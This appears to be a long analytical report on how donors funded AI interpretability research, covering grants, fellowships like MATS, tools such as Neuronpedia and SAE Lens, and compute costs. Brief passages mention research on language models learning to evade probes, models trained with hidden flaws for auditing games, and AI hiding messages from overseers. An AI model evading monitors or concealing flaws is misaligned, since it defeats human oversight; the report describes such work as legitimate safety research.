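Rumbelow's grant is a clearer example of funding that led to a new organization. In early 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave her $195,000 to start an interpretability organization. The manager who evaluated the application was excited mainly by her earlier work with Matthew Watkins in the MATS program, where they found strings of text, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", that made language models behave strangely. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow* dates the award to April 14, 2023, and lists the launch of Leap Laboratories as its outcome.

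Rumbelow planned to automate interpretability methods that work on many kinds of model, and eventually to pay for long-term research by selling applications. This was quite different from Olah's program of tracing circuits through one network's parameters. Open Philanthropy later added $230,000 for the same general idea. According to Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research*, which reproduces the grant description, the funder relied mainly on the recommendation of an outside technical adviser. In both cases, one expert's opinion seems to have been decisive. The two grants broadened the range of funded approaches, but the launch of an organization is an early result and doesn't show whether the approach worked.

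### Timaeus and the 53-fold return

Timaeus began as a six-month project on "developmental interpretability", its approach to studying neural networks as they train. The researchers looked for abrupt changes during training using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that few people had applied to AI safety. In August 2023 four Manifund regrantors gave the project $143,200, its first research funding. Most of the money came from Evan Hubinger, who had mentored the project's leader, Jesse Hoogland, in MATS. The other regrantors were Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd.

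Hubinger could judge Hoogland from experience, which Richardson considers the ideal situation for regranting. But an equally good researcher who had never met a regrantor would have had a harder time getting a grant.

Hoogland says that the grant let the team start months earlier and that, because it was public, it helped them win money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This account is plausible, though grant recipients have reasons to be generous to their first donors. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) describes "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to go first, and published endorsements from four people could end that wait. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found other money anyway. The best-supported conclusion is therefore that the grant gave Timaeus a head start of some months and may have kept the project from stalling.

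Manifund makes a far bigger claim. It says that if Timaeus had been a startup, the regrantors' $143,000 stake would have grown 53-fold and be worth $7.6 million. The calculation has three steps:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023 from all sources, mainly the regrantors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
2. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million.
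3. Dividing $32 million by $599,700 gives 53. Multiplying the regrantors' $143,000 by 53 gives $7.6 million.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 20% share of credit assigned to Timaeus is a guess. Manifund calls it conservative, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. At 50% the return would be 133-fold, and at 5% it would be 13-fold. Manifund also says this grant alone would more than repay its $5.2 million regranting budget to date, which is true only if Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit.

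The comparison with startups also depends on how the imaginary shares are diluted. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same amount of "impact equity" every year. Startups usually issue new shares when they raise money, which shrinks existing shareholders' portions. If Timaeus had sold new shares worth 10% of the organization in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the early donors would have kept 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of their original portion, and their return would be 39-fold. At 20% a year, the return would be 27-fold and the stake would be worth $3.9 million, which is less than the regranting budget.

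More seriously, none of these numbers measures research. The calculation values one funder's grant by the size of another funder's later grant. If Coefficient Giving had given Resolution $80 million, the return on the 2023 grant would have halved, even though Timaeus's papers would be the same. The size of the later grant is informative if Coefficient Giving judged the research well, and it does show that the regrantors spotted people whom a much larger funder later wanted to back. But the $160 million pays for future work, and unlike a startup's valuation, it can't eventually be checked against revenue.

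A valuation based on results would start with the papers. Richardson writes that Timaeus and its collaborators have published many, and that their central idea that important abrupt changes occur during training seems to have held up, but he says he is poorly placed to judge the research agenda. An independent reviewer would have to ask whether developmental interpretability has explained or predicted anything that other methods could not.

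### The grants nobody writes about

Timaeus is one of six successes in Manifund's 2026 appeal for donations. Manifund chose them partly by asking an AI model to rank its regrants in hindsight. It argues that a few successes are enough to prove the program's value, because most of the benefit of early-stage giving comes from rare hits. That may be a fair defense of the program as a whole, but the six examples are much weaker evidence that grants cause success, since they leave out the recipients who achieved little and the people who succeeded without a grant.

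Richardson's review includes three regrants that he considered poor fits, which is more than most funders publish. But all three were large grants to organizations that already had other funding, not failed interpretability projects, and he objected mainly to using regranting for them.

Neither Manifund nor the Long-Term Future Fund appears to have published a complete list of outcomes for its interpretability grants. Manifund links to a dashboard of every regrant, and recipients can post progress reports on its site, so an outsider could assemble a fuller record. The Long-Term Future Fund's list of grants gives purposes and amounts but no results. Anyone compiling a complete list would have to look up each recipient, and would still miss those who asked the Long-Term Future Fund for anonymity, including the recipients of four of the ten grants that name interpretability.

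Joseph Bloom's progress report shows what such a record could contain. Bloom was using small grants to study circuits in decision transformers, networks that learn to choose actions in simple simulated worlds. He wrote in an early 2024 update on Manifund that the work had gone more slowly than he expected, that other people's progress might have made it redundant, and that he couldn't claim to have advanced the field much. He had therefore moved to sparse autoencoders. The grant was a disappointment when judged by its stated purpose, but Manifund now lists it among its best because of what Bloom did next.

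### Who paid for an early sparse autoencoder paper

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular in interpretability after several groups applied them to language models in 2023. In one of the first papers, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two small open models. They had GPT-4 describe what each SAE entry responded to, then had GPT-3.5 predict the entry's activity from the description. The predictions were better for SAE entries than for individual neurons or for directions found by older statistical methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers. Replacing one layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction also made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

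The acknowledgments list several small contributions. The Long-Term Future Fund supported Logan Riggs, Open Philanthropy supported Robert Huben, and MATS helped Hoagy Cunningham. OpenAI donated credits for the automatic descriptions, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided the computing through EleutherAI.

None of this proves that funders chose SAEs. The Long-Term Future Fund lists a $20,000 grant to Cunningham in October 2022 to study how to stop AI systems from hiding messages in human-readable representations. It also lists two $40,000 grants in 2022 to a Logan Smith, apparently the same person as Riggs, one for language-model tools to help alignment researchers and the other for work on how training shapes a model's values. The fund paid for these researchers to work in the field, and they later found the method by building on an earlier report by Lee Sharkey and others.

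This kind of effect on the agenda is easy to miss in a list of grants, because the description names the wrong topic. It also depended on timing, since all three grants came before the fund raised its bar. If Cunningham's grant and Riggs's later one had each faced the average 28% risk of falling below the new bar, there was nearly an even chance that at least one would have gone unfunded. The researchers might have found other support, and other groups were already working on SAEs, so the method would almost certainly have been developed anyway, but it is less certain that these particular people would have worked on it.

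The paper also thanks Jake Mendel, who later became Open Philanthropy's grantmaker for interpretability, for discussions of the experiments.

### Neuronpedia and SAE Lens

Neuronpedia, now a website for exploring features in language models, started in 2023 as a game. Its creator, Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, wanted the public to help explain what individual neurons do. Austin Chen gave Lin $2,500 from his regranting budget as a reward for a demo Lin had already built. According to the comments on Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen thought the site was very well made and that Lin had a good record of releasing apps, but he had little idea whether it would help AI safety. Another commenter asked why the AI couldn't write the explanations itself.

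Manifund describes the $2,500 as Neuronpedia's first funding. But Lin confirmed another grant of $25,000 in the same discussion, so Manifund's money was at most a small part of the early support. The $2,500 may have mattered more as encouragement. Chen estimated that the demonstration would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates.

Bloom received a separate $25,000 grant, also through Manifund, in July 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund had already approved $50,000 that February for six months of his research. The manager who recommended the earlier grant thought Bloom would otherwise look for other funding or an engineering job at a safety organization, and encouraged him to apply for such jobs anyway. Manifund's grant let him work independently for another six months.

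In late 2023, Bloom asked Nanda and his two main Manifund donors whether he could switch to SAEs, and they agreed. Under a stricter grant, he might have had to finish work he no longer thought was the best use of his time. With Nanda supervising him in MATS, he built a library for training SAEs, which became SAE Lens. By then he also had another six months of funding from Lightspeed Grants, another small-grants program, so no single donor can take full credit for the library.

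Lin made a similar change in early 2024, when he gave up the game and worked with Bloom to put Bloom's SAEs on Neuronpedia. This produced about 295,000 "dashboards", pages that display the texts on which an entry is active. The commenter who had asked about automatic explanations was right about the direction, since AI models now write many of the explanations on the site. By February 9, Lin had run out of grant money and was paying the costs himself while working more than 70 hours a week. The Long-Term Future Fund then provided funding, and Manifund lists OpenAI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among later donors.

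The two tools soon supported work by a large company. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, and Bloom's and Lin's organization, Decode Research, set out to make 40 million dashboards for it. Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards* records a grant only for compute. Nanda, whom Open Philanthropy had once paid to work independently, suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. He now worked at Google DeepMind, so he was directing philanthropic money toward making his employer's SAEs easier to use.

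*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced that anyone could use Neuronpedia's code and four terabytes of its data for free. Manifund reports that researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia. By spring 2026, 794 people had bookmarked its code on the software site GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms, and SourcePulse's *SAELens* lists 1,220 bookmarks for SAE Lens. Bookmarks are weak evidence of use, but these are substantial numbers for a specialized field.

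Free tools can change which method a researcher chooses without changing anyone's opinion of the methods. Suppose SAEs and a rival method each require six weeks of software work and six weeks of experiments. A student with ten weeks can finish neither. If a free library cuts the software work for SAEs to one week, the SAE project takes seven weeks and the rival still takes twelve. The student will probably choose SAEs, even if she thinks the rival is somewhat more likely to produce something interesting.

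The SAE Lens documentation shows researchers how to load one of DeepMind's SAEs in a few lines of code, which saves them from having to train their own. Neuronpedia may already have an explanation of each entry.

The same tools make it easier to find out that SAEs are disappointing. A skeptic can download an SAE and compare it with a probe or a prompt in an afternoon. Neuronpedia users can type in a sentence to check whether a feature activates as its explanation predicts, and the site has since added tools for steering and circuits. A free library for one method makes that method the default for beginners, but it doesn't guarantee that the field will stay with it.

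### What the computing costs

Cunningham and colleagues could train one SAE on a small model in under an hour on a single graphics processor (GPU), but in his Manifund update, Bloom estimated 12 hours at $3 an hour for each SAE on GPT-2 small, or about $400 for twelve SAEs. He called this a lower bound and thought his earlier computing budget of $10,000 a year might be two to five times too small.

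The gap between methods is easier to see with a mid-sized open model. Suppose it has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, and each layer's activity is a list of 4,096 numbers. As a rule of thumb, running a network takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and training takes six. Suppose also that a GPU costs $3 an hour and does 50 trillion useful operations a second.

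To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on 2,000 labeled statements of 50 tokens each, which takes about 32 seconds. Training the classifier costs almost nothing. If a person needs a minute to label each statement and earns $20 an hour, the labels cost about $670.

The researcher trains one SAE per layer, using a billion tokens of text. Each SAE has 65,536 entries and about 537 million parameters. Together the SAEs have 2.1 million entries, and an AI model writes an explanation of each entry for a tenth of a cent.

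| Expense | Probe | New SAEs for every layer | SAEs and explanations somebody has released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $0.03 | $270 | $0.03 |
| Training | almost nothing | $1,720 | $0 |
| Labels or explanations | $670 | $2,100 | $0 |
| Total | $670 | $4,090 | $0.03 |

Computing for the new SAEs costs about 75,000 times as much as computing for the probe. These figures are idealized, and failed training runs and slow software would raise the SAE costs. The last column assumes that the researcher only wants to explore 2,000 statements. Testing whether an SAE entry detects lies would require some labels too.

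Even so, which method is cheaper depends on what a researcher can get for free. A probe is much cheaper for a researcher who must pay for everything, but one who can download SAEs may find them cheaper than labeling data for a probe. Whoever paid for the released SAEs lowered the cost of using them for every later researcher. A free set of labeled statements would do the same for probes, and would probably cost the funder less.

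Funders can also pay for computing without favoring a method. In its 2026 interpretability pilot, Schmidt Sciences let applicants choose between money for computing and access to its own machines. It also offered help from software engineers and credits for using leading companies' models. Money is more flexible, but Bloom mildly preferred access to a shared cluster because he found the prospect of managing a large computing budget stressful.

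Credits are more limited because they usually give only black-box access to a company's model, so researchers can't use them to train a probe or an SAE on it. They are useful for automatic explanations, as in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and for the black-box baselines that Schmidt Sciences requires. A funder that offered only credits would push applicants toward black-box work, even if its call for proposals was about interpretability.

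The National Deep Inference Fabric is a public alternative. The US National Science Foundation gave $9 million for it to a team led by David Bau at Northeastern University, who also received funding through Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. It runs large open models on shared machines and lets researchers inspect and alter the models' internal activity remotely. Researchers can use it to train probes, steer models or trace circuits. Unlike a library of trained SAEs, it lowers the cost of working on large models without making one of these methods much cheaper than the others.

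## Fellowships and courses that train interpretability researchers

Interpretability projects need people who know how to do them, even when the tools are free. Many newcomers learn through courses and fellowships, and Open Philanthropy is the largest known donor to these programs. Its grants have mostly been for AI safety training in general. The programs and their mentors decide how much of the training is interpretability and which methods people learn.

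The usual route has four steps, though plenty of people skip some of them.

| Step | Who pays | Who chooses the people | Who chooses the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | Often Open Philanthropy | Course staff, or nobody if the course is online | The course's authors |
| Mentored fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks | Open Philanthropy and smaller donors | Mentors, within limits set by the program | Mentor and fellow |
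| Extension of 4 to 12 months | In 2024, usually the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy | The program, the mentor and the outside funder | Mostly the fellow |
| Job | An employer, or another grant for those who stay independent | The employer or grantmaker | The employer or the researcher |

### Courses

ARENA, the engineering course for alignment researchers, received £845,790 from Open Philanthropy in January 2025. Interpretability is one of the four main chapters of its 2025 curriculum, alongside deep learning basics, reinforcement learning and evaluations. Students build a transformer, search for simple circuits with Nanda's TransformerLens library, and do exercises on superposition, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and probes. If the grant were split equally among the chapters, about £210,000 would go to interpretability. The grant description that Longterm Wiki reproduces doesn't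 mention interpretability, so a search for that word would miss this funding.

Open Philanthropy chose the subject more directly in a much smaller grant of $30,000 to Sincxpress Education for an online course on mechanistic interpretability and free YouTube videos. According to Longterm Wiki's *Sincxpress Education*, Open Philanthropy had invited applications for courses on a range of topics relevant to its grantmaking. The description defines the field as reverse engineering, much as Olah had in 2021.

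Some grants fund teaching along with research. Open Philanthropy gave $737,000 to the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group for work of this kind, led by Atticus Geiger. Trainees presumably learn Geiger's approach, so the decision to fund one researcher affected both the research and the teaching.

Redwood Research ran a residency in Berkeley in the winter of 2022–23 devoted entirely to mechanistic interpretability. Residents tried to explain how small language models produce particular behaviors, and tested their explanations with Redwood's own method, *causal scrubbing*. The method replaces the activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant with activity from other inputs, then checks whether the model still behaves the same way. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $4,300 for two people to attend. This funding helped decide only who was trained, because Redwood chose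 the subject and the method.

### How MATS chooses mentors and fellows

MATS is the largest of these programs. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $1,008,127 for it in April 2022. In June 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $3,382,029 for two further cohorts and later added $2,321,550 for the second cohort's research costs, according to its *MATS Research*. Open Philanthropy's support reached about $24 million in 2025. The 2024 description lists interpretability as one of three fields, alongside alignment and governance. If a third of the $3.4 million went to interpretability, that share was about $1.1 million, more than any single grant in the strictest count of interpretability funding.

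MATS chooses mentors before fellows. *MATS mentor selection* (Filan and Kidd, 2025) describes the process for the winter 2024–25 cohort. MATS received 87 applications from prospective mentors, who together wanted 223 fellows, but it expected to take 80. Twelve advisors rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and chose among those between 5 and 7 partly to make the research more varied. Mentors then picked their fellows, and the fellows often picked specific projects.

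A funder can influence this process without attaching conditions to a grant. Drew, Kidd and Vaughan (2024) write in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the number of fellows depends on the budget, which depends somewhat on funders' enthusiasm for that round's mentors. The twelve advisors also included people from grantmaking organizations. Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau of Coefficient Giving are MATS mentors, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, although their fellows learn grantmaking.

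In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants. A separate organization, AI Safety Support, offered stipends of $30 an hour, or $12,000 for ten full-time weeks. Lowering the rate from $40 made room for about 18 more people. Mentors still wanted more fellows than MATS could afford, so the executive team decided how many each mentor would get. It might give an experienced mentor a fourth fellow before giving a newer mentor a first one.

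Fellows also reported what they would most likely have done that winter without MATS. About 24% would have done alignment research on their own, 13% would have done it with another mentor, 21% would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. These are guesses by people who had just joined the program, but they suggest that MATS brought some fellows into the field sooner and gave many others better supervision for work they would have done anyway.

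### Extensions and jobs

Ten weeks is rarely enough to finish a paper, so most fellows apply to continue. In reviewing these applications in 2024, MATS considered the mentor's endorsement, the fellow's research plan, and whether the fellow had found outside money. Of the 42 fellows who asked the Long-Term Future Fund for a grant, 30 got one.

The fund affected the training too. MATS modeled its research plan assignment on the fund's application form, and Thomas Larsen, one of the fund's managers, gave a workshop on how it made decisions. Fellows who wanted to do interpretability therefore had to learn to explain how it would reduce a risk from AI. This probably changed how they described their projects more than which projects they chose, since most had started the research before they wrote the plan. By the end of the training, 82% of fellows felt confident about writing a grant proposal,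 whereas 69% had felt unconfident at the start.

MATS now advertises a funded extension of 6 to 12 months and accepts roughly 80% of the fellows who apply for it, according to its *Summer 2026*. If fellows no longer need outside money, they have one less obstacle, but their projects also miss an outside review.

MATS fellows found it harder to get a job than to extend their fellowship. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 fellows, half of whom responded to a survey about five months after the extension ended. Of the respondents, a third were doing independent research, 22% were in doctoral programs and 17% had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company's safety team, but the retrospective found no clear case of anyone doing so. One fellow co-founded Decode Research, the organization behind Neuronpedia. Independent researchers usually need grants, so many of these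 fellows were likely to return to the same few funders.

### Doctoral students

The Open Phil AI Fellowship supported doctoral students for up to five years. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* gives totals for four classes, from 2019 to 2022, that add up to about $7.5 million for 33 students. The 2022 class had eleven students and a budget of $1.84 million. The Future of Life Institute paid half the cost for five of them.

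Open Philanthropy selected people who wanted to focus their research on the long-term effects of AI, and let them decide which research was most valuable. Four of the eleven student profiles from 2022 mention interpretability or explainability, and none mentions circuits. Two of those four students, Adam Gleave and Erik Jenner, had tried to interpret reward functions, which score an AI system's behavior during training.

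Jenner was a MATS mentor by winter 2023–24. He later supervised Rohan Gupta's study of whether a language model can learn to fool probes. MATS lists the study among its fellows' work. Models easily evaded probes that scored one token at a time but had more difficulty evading those that scored a whole passage. So a fellowship with no assigned topic eventually helped train someone who worked on probes, though Jenner might well have mentored without it.

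### One mentor, fifty researchers

Funding a mentor's place in a fellowship program can affect many more people than a grant for one researcher's work, because the mentor trains new fellows every year and some of them become mentors. The best-documented group of fellows under one mentor, called a stream, is Neel Nanda's. He worked independently with Open Philanthropy funding before he joined Google DeepMind.

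In winter 2023–24 Nanda admitted 30 people to a month of remote training and kept 10 for the research phase. Those 10 made up 16% of that cohort's fellows. The trainees learned the basic techniques, including SAEs, and debated whether mechanistic interpretability is useful at all. They read Anthropic's papers on transformer circuits, superposition and SAEs, and the 2022 study of a circuit in GPT-2 small. Twenty-four trainees received $4,800 each, about $115,000 in total, and 15 others took part without pay because funding was short.

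By August 2025 the stream had become more selective. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, applicants first spent about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice. About 32 would enter a five-week online phase, and about eight would continue to a 12-week research phase, working in pairs. Each pair would meet Nanda for 1.5 hours a week, so four pairs would take up 72 hours of his scheduled time in total. If they did as well as recent fellows, they would produce four papers at leading conferences.

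In three years, Nanda mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at top conferences. Seven of his former fellows did interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led teams at the UK AI Security Institute. One of the two is presumably Joseph Bloom, who developed SAE Lens. He now heads the institute's model transparency work and has mentored in another training program, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

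Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's, now leads an interpretability team under Nanda at Google DeepMind and has his own MATS stream. He also planned to interview people from Nanda's training whom Nanda couldn't take on. If Conmy and Bloom each took three fellows twice a year, the typical size of a fellow's group in winter 2024–25, they would train 12 people a year, compared with Nanda's average of about 17. Two successful graduates out of 50 would then be enough to increase the number of people learning in this tradition by 70%.

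Fellows in other MATS streams have also become mentors. Jesse Hoogland and Jessica Rumbelow had both done so by winter 2023–24, when Hoogland's former mentor, Evan Hubinger, was still mentoring alongside them. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

Nanda picks people who are already good, so neither the mentor nor the donor who paid for the places can take credit for everything these people did afterwards. He notes that Conmy had written several strong interpretability papers before joining, so the most striking example of the multiplier is also someone who probably needed the program least. But five of the eight fellows in Nanda's mid-2025 group had little previous experience of mechanistic interpretability, and the program seems much more likely to have mattered for them.

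Trainees who narrowly miss the research phase would make a useful comparison group. Nanda has helped eight to ten such trainees from one cohort write papers, and five found other mentors. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 13 of the 23 Nanda trainees who were also in MATS's main application pool in summer 2026 (57%) earned an offer or a place on a waiting list, compared with 19% of all finalists for experimental research. Some of those 13 may owe their places to Nanda's own selection. Eight of them had scored too low in MATS's general review to reach the final stage that way, so who picks the fellows affects who gets in.

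### Interpretability's share of MATS

MATS has measured its mix of research differently from cohort to cohort, so small changes in this table mean little.

| Cohort | What the share measures | All interpretability | Mechanistic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects | not given | about 20% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Final talks | 52% | 37% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows' research | 44% | not given |
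| Summer 2024 | Fellows' research, as planned | 35% | not given |
| Winter 2024–25 | Mentors | below its share of applicants | not given |
| Summer 2026 | Streams doing experimental research, without Nanda's | 24% (8 of 34) | not given |

The first row comes from *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* and the last from MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*. Counting streams probably understates interpretability in 2026, since Nanda usually has more fellows than other mentors. Even so, it is fairly clear that mechanistic interpretability grew quickly in late 2023, as SAEs were becoming popular, and that interpretability as a whole then declined relative to other areas.

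MATS deliberately caused much of that decline. Drew and colleagues judged that mechanistic interpretability was overrepresented and planned to move places to evaluations of what models can do, ways of supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check, and *control*, which tries to prevent harm even from a model that intends it. They worried about balance in general because a cohort of about 60 was large relative to a field of perhaps 500 technical researchers, so MATS could steer the field without meaning to.

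There is no public sign that a donor asked for the change. Open Philanthropy's June 2024 grants covered the two cohorts in which MATS began making the change, and the grant description included no quota for any field. The 2025 call for proposals, with its warning about too much work on a small part of the research landscape, came later. MATS and Open Philanthropy may have reached similar conclusions separately or through unpublished conversations.

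### Did the programs create the interest?

So many newcomers may have chosen interpretability because the programs made it attractive. Newcomers to the field had a well-known mentor, a month of organized training and free tools, and they needed only a small model for a first project. In the 2024 extension group, some fellows named TransformerLens and Nanda's training as good ways to learn, while others described working out their methods by trial and error. More than 60% of the winter 2023–24 fellows finished the program worried about their publication record, which is a good reason to join a stream that reliably produces papers. Nanda reports that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed the 12-hour task so much that they decided to pursue research careers.

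A commenter on the summer 2023 retrospective raised a related worry, that MATS was drifting toward projects with quick, legible results and neglecting more speculative ones. MATS disagreed. Evaluations and demonstrations made up a third of that cohort's projects, well ahead of mechanistic interpretability, so if easy projects were the main attraction, other fields offered them too.

The other possibility is that MATS followed what applicants already wanted. In early 2024 interpretability was the most popular field among more than 1,300 applicants and 54 potential mentors, and MATS reduced its share anyway. If the programs had created most of the demand, offering fewer places should have weakened it after a while. Two years later, in summer 2026, demand was still strong:

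| Type of stream | Streams | Applicants | Applicants per stream | Offered a place or waitlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, without Nanda's | 8 | 604 | 76 | 6.8% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 11 | 699 | 64 | 8.6% |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 9.4% |

Interpretability had the most applicants per stream and the lowest success rate. Applicant numbers are an imperfect measure of interest, because people could apply to as many streams as they liked. In the eight interpretability streams, applicants whose mathematics scores were one standard deviation higher had about 3.2 times the odds of success, compared with 1.2 times in control and oversight, though the estimate rests on few successful applicants.

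MATS also didn't need to focus heavily on interpretability to attract people. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024 and 2,210 for summer 2026. But this growth doesn't rule out an earlier influence from interpretability. Someone who applied in 2026 may have become interested through an ARENA exercise or a former fellow's paper, and cutting places at MATS would not have removed either.

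Alumni surveys are less helpful on this question. In a 2025 MATS survey, the benefits former fellows mentioned most were better research skills, a stronger résumé, professional connections and a mentor's reference. The respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and these benefits would matter in any field. However, the benefits could help explain why people might stay in the area where they trained, since their skills, contacts and references are there.

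The programs probably didn't create most of the interest in interpretability, but they turned it into far more trained researchers than there would otherwise have been. Mentors had more influence over methods. One mentor told MATS that "the whole line of steering vectors" came from mentoring in the program. In summer 2024 Nanda's fellows were still improving SAEs. According to MATS, Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask, for example, improved an SAE's reconstructions by letting it use more entries on some pieces of text than on others. The following February, Open Philanthropy gave low priority to similar modifications.

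Since mid-2024, Nanda has been more pessimistic about reverse engineering whole networks and more interested in practical uses, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. In 2025 he told applicants that it is easy to waste effort on SAEs when a simpler method would do. Fellows from the winter 2025 cohort worked with him and Conmy on a black-box study, which needed no access to a model's internals. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X, and found that the models sometimes produced plausible arguments for "yes" both times. Donors were still funding places in his interpretability stream, although he had decided that some of its best projects were black-box.

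## Grants to university labs and nonprofit organizations

Interpretability researchers who want a long-term job outside the AI companies usually have to find one at a university lab or a nonprofit. Philanthropists fund both. They usually specify interpretability as the subject of their grants to labs, but not of their largest grants to nonprofits. Two of the nonprofits later moved away from interpretability.

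### What each kind of grant allows

The type of grant affects how easily researchers can change direction when a method fails. A project grant pays for a particular method, or at least a particular subject, so the researcher has to stay close to it or ask permission to change, as Joseph Bloom did before he moved to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A grant for a postdoctoral post, a temporary research job after a doctorate, is tied to one person, who can usually change topics if the head of the lab agrees. An organization with general support can close the project and move its staff to other work the same week without asking permission, although its donors may take this into account when it next asks for money.

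The length of a grant also affects what a group can try. Suppose a professor receives a two-year grant in January and hires a doctoral student who starts in September. The professor wants to show the funder a published paper when asking for a renewal, four months before the money runs out. If peer review takes another four months, the student must submit the paper 16 months into the grant, after only eight months of work. On a one-year grant, the paper would be due in April, before the student arrived. Short grants therefore suit people already in the lab and research already under way. This may be another reason most recipients of Open Philanthropy's 2022 awards continued in their existing directions.

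### David Bau's lab at Northeastern

Bau's lab is the best-documented academic case. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern University $562,128 over two years for his research on interpreting large language models. This was apparently in addition to his share of the awards announced that April, which Open Philanthropy lists separately. In 2023, it added $116,072 for a postdoctoral position for Sam Marks. In 2024, it gave the lab $1,095,017 over another two years, which raised the annual rate from about $281,000 to $548,000.

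The three grants total $1.77 million and are all for interpretability research, but none of the published descriptions requires a particular method. Bau could therefore plan about four years of work on the same broad subject, but no more than two years at a time.

The first of these grants is the most likely source of the Open Philanthropy money that the lab acknowledged in its 2023 paper on how models represent tasks. In 2024, Marks, Bau, Belinkov and others published a study of "sparse feature circuits", which they built from SAE features instead of neurons. A person could label many of these features.

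Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can help correct a classifier that relies on the wrong information. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize professions from short biographies, but every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man. The classifier may learn to detect gender instead. A person can read the labels of the SAE features it relies on and switch off the ones about gender, after which the classifier does much better on male nurses and female professors. This is more interesting than ordinary retraining because it doesn't require any examples of male nurses.

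Marks was looking for applications that would work even with a little insight into a model, a more modest aim than the complete understanding Olah had asked for in 2021. Open Philanthropy had described the position as research on mechanistic interpretability, which was broad enough for Marks to choose his own approach. He was an able newcomer who had trained as a mathematician, and the position probably also helped him settle in the field, though he might have found another job in it.

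Marks has since moved to Anthropic and worked there on auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. Greenblatt, discussing this work with Shlegeris in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, observes that the auditors have mostly succeeded by noticing that individual features were active, without explaining the model in detail. Aaron Mueller, another postdoc on the circuits paper, became a professor at Boston University.

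### Stanford and Harvard

Open Philanthropy recommended $743,500 for interpretability research led by Christopher Potts at Stanford. Good Ventures calls this a gift, a term that universities generally use for money with fewer contractual obligations than a grant. Potts could probably change the details of the research more easily than a professor with a tightly specified project grant, but the subject was still interpretability.

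Atticus Geiger, who runs the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, was Potts's doctoral student. Nearly half the money from the seven Open Philanthropy grants in the strictest count of interpretability funding therefore went to two closely connected groups, through the gift and the $737,000 for Geiger's group.

Longview Philanthropy recommended a smaller grant for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard. According to Giving What We Can, the grant was $110,000, mostly to set up a computing cluster and hire graduate students or possibly postdocs. If half the money paid for a student for a year, the other half would rent two graphics processors continuously for about as long, at $3 an hour each.

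Longview asked other researchers about the pair's previous work and met with the pair to discuss how they would spend the money. Wattenberg had contributed to an influential study of superposition. The grant paid for the pair to look for "models of the world" inside networks, such as a representation of the board in a network that plays Othello, and to build tools to help other people examine networks. In making its case, Giving What We Can noted that OpenAI had found reasonably clear explanations for only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, or 0.3%.

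Wattenberg and Viégas also hoped to build dashboards that show how an AI system models its user and itself. In 2024 their group made a prototype that uses probes to display a chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and wealth. The prototype is close to the plan in the grant description, though it is unclear how much the $110,000 contributed. Adding this grant and Bau's from November 2022 raises the strictest count from about $3.7 million to about $4.35 million.

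### Nonprofits

Nonprofits have mostly received general support.

| Organization | Support | Tied to interpretability? | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | A grant from Open Philanthropy | Yes | Continued |
| Redwood Research | $25.4M from Open Philanthropy, 2021 to June 2023 | No | Dropped as a main program around the start of 2023 |
| Apollo Research | $251,000 recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | No | No interpretability team listed by May 2026 |
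| FAR AI | $28.7M, 2025 | Mostly not | Continued as one program among several |
| Timaeus | $1.56M from Open Philanthropy, January 2025; $619,000 recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 and 2025 | No | Became part of a larger program of alignment theory |

These sums are incomplete. For example, Longterm Wiki lists two more grants to Redwood that may have come from another funder, one of $1.3 million in January 2022 and one of $1.1 million in January 2023.

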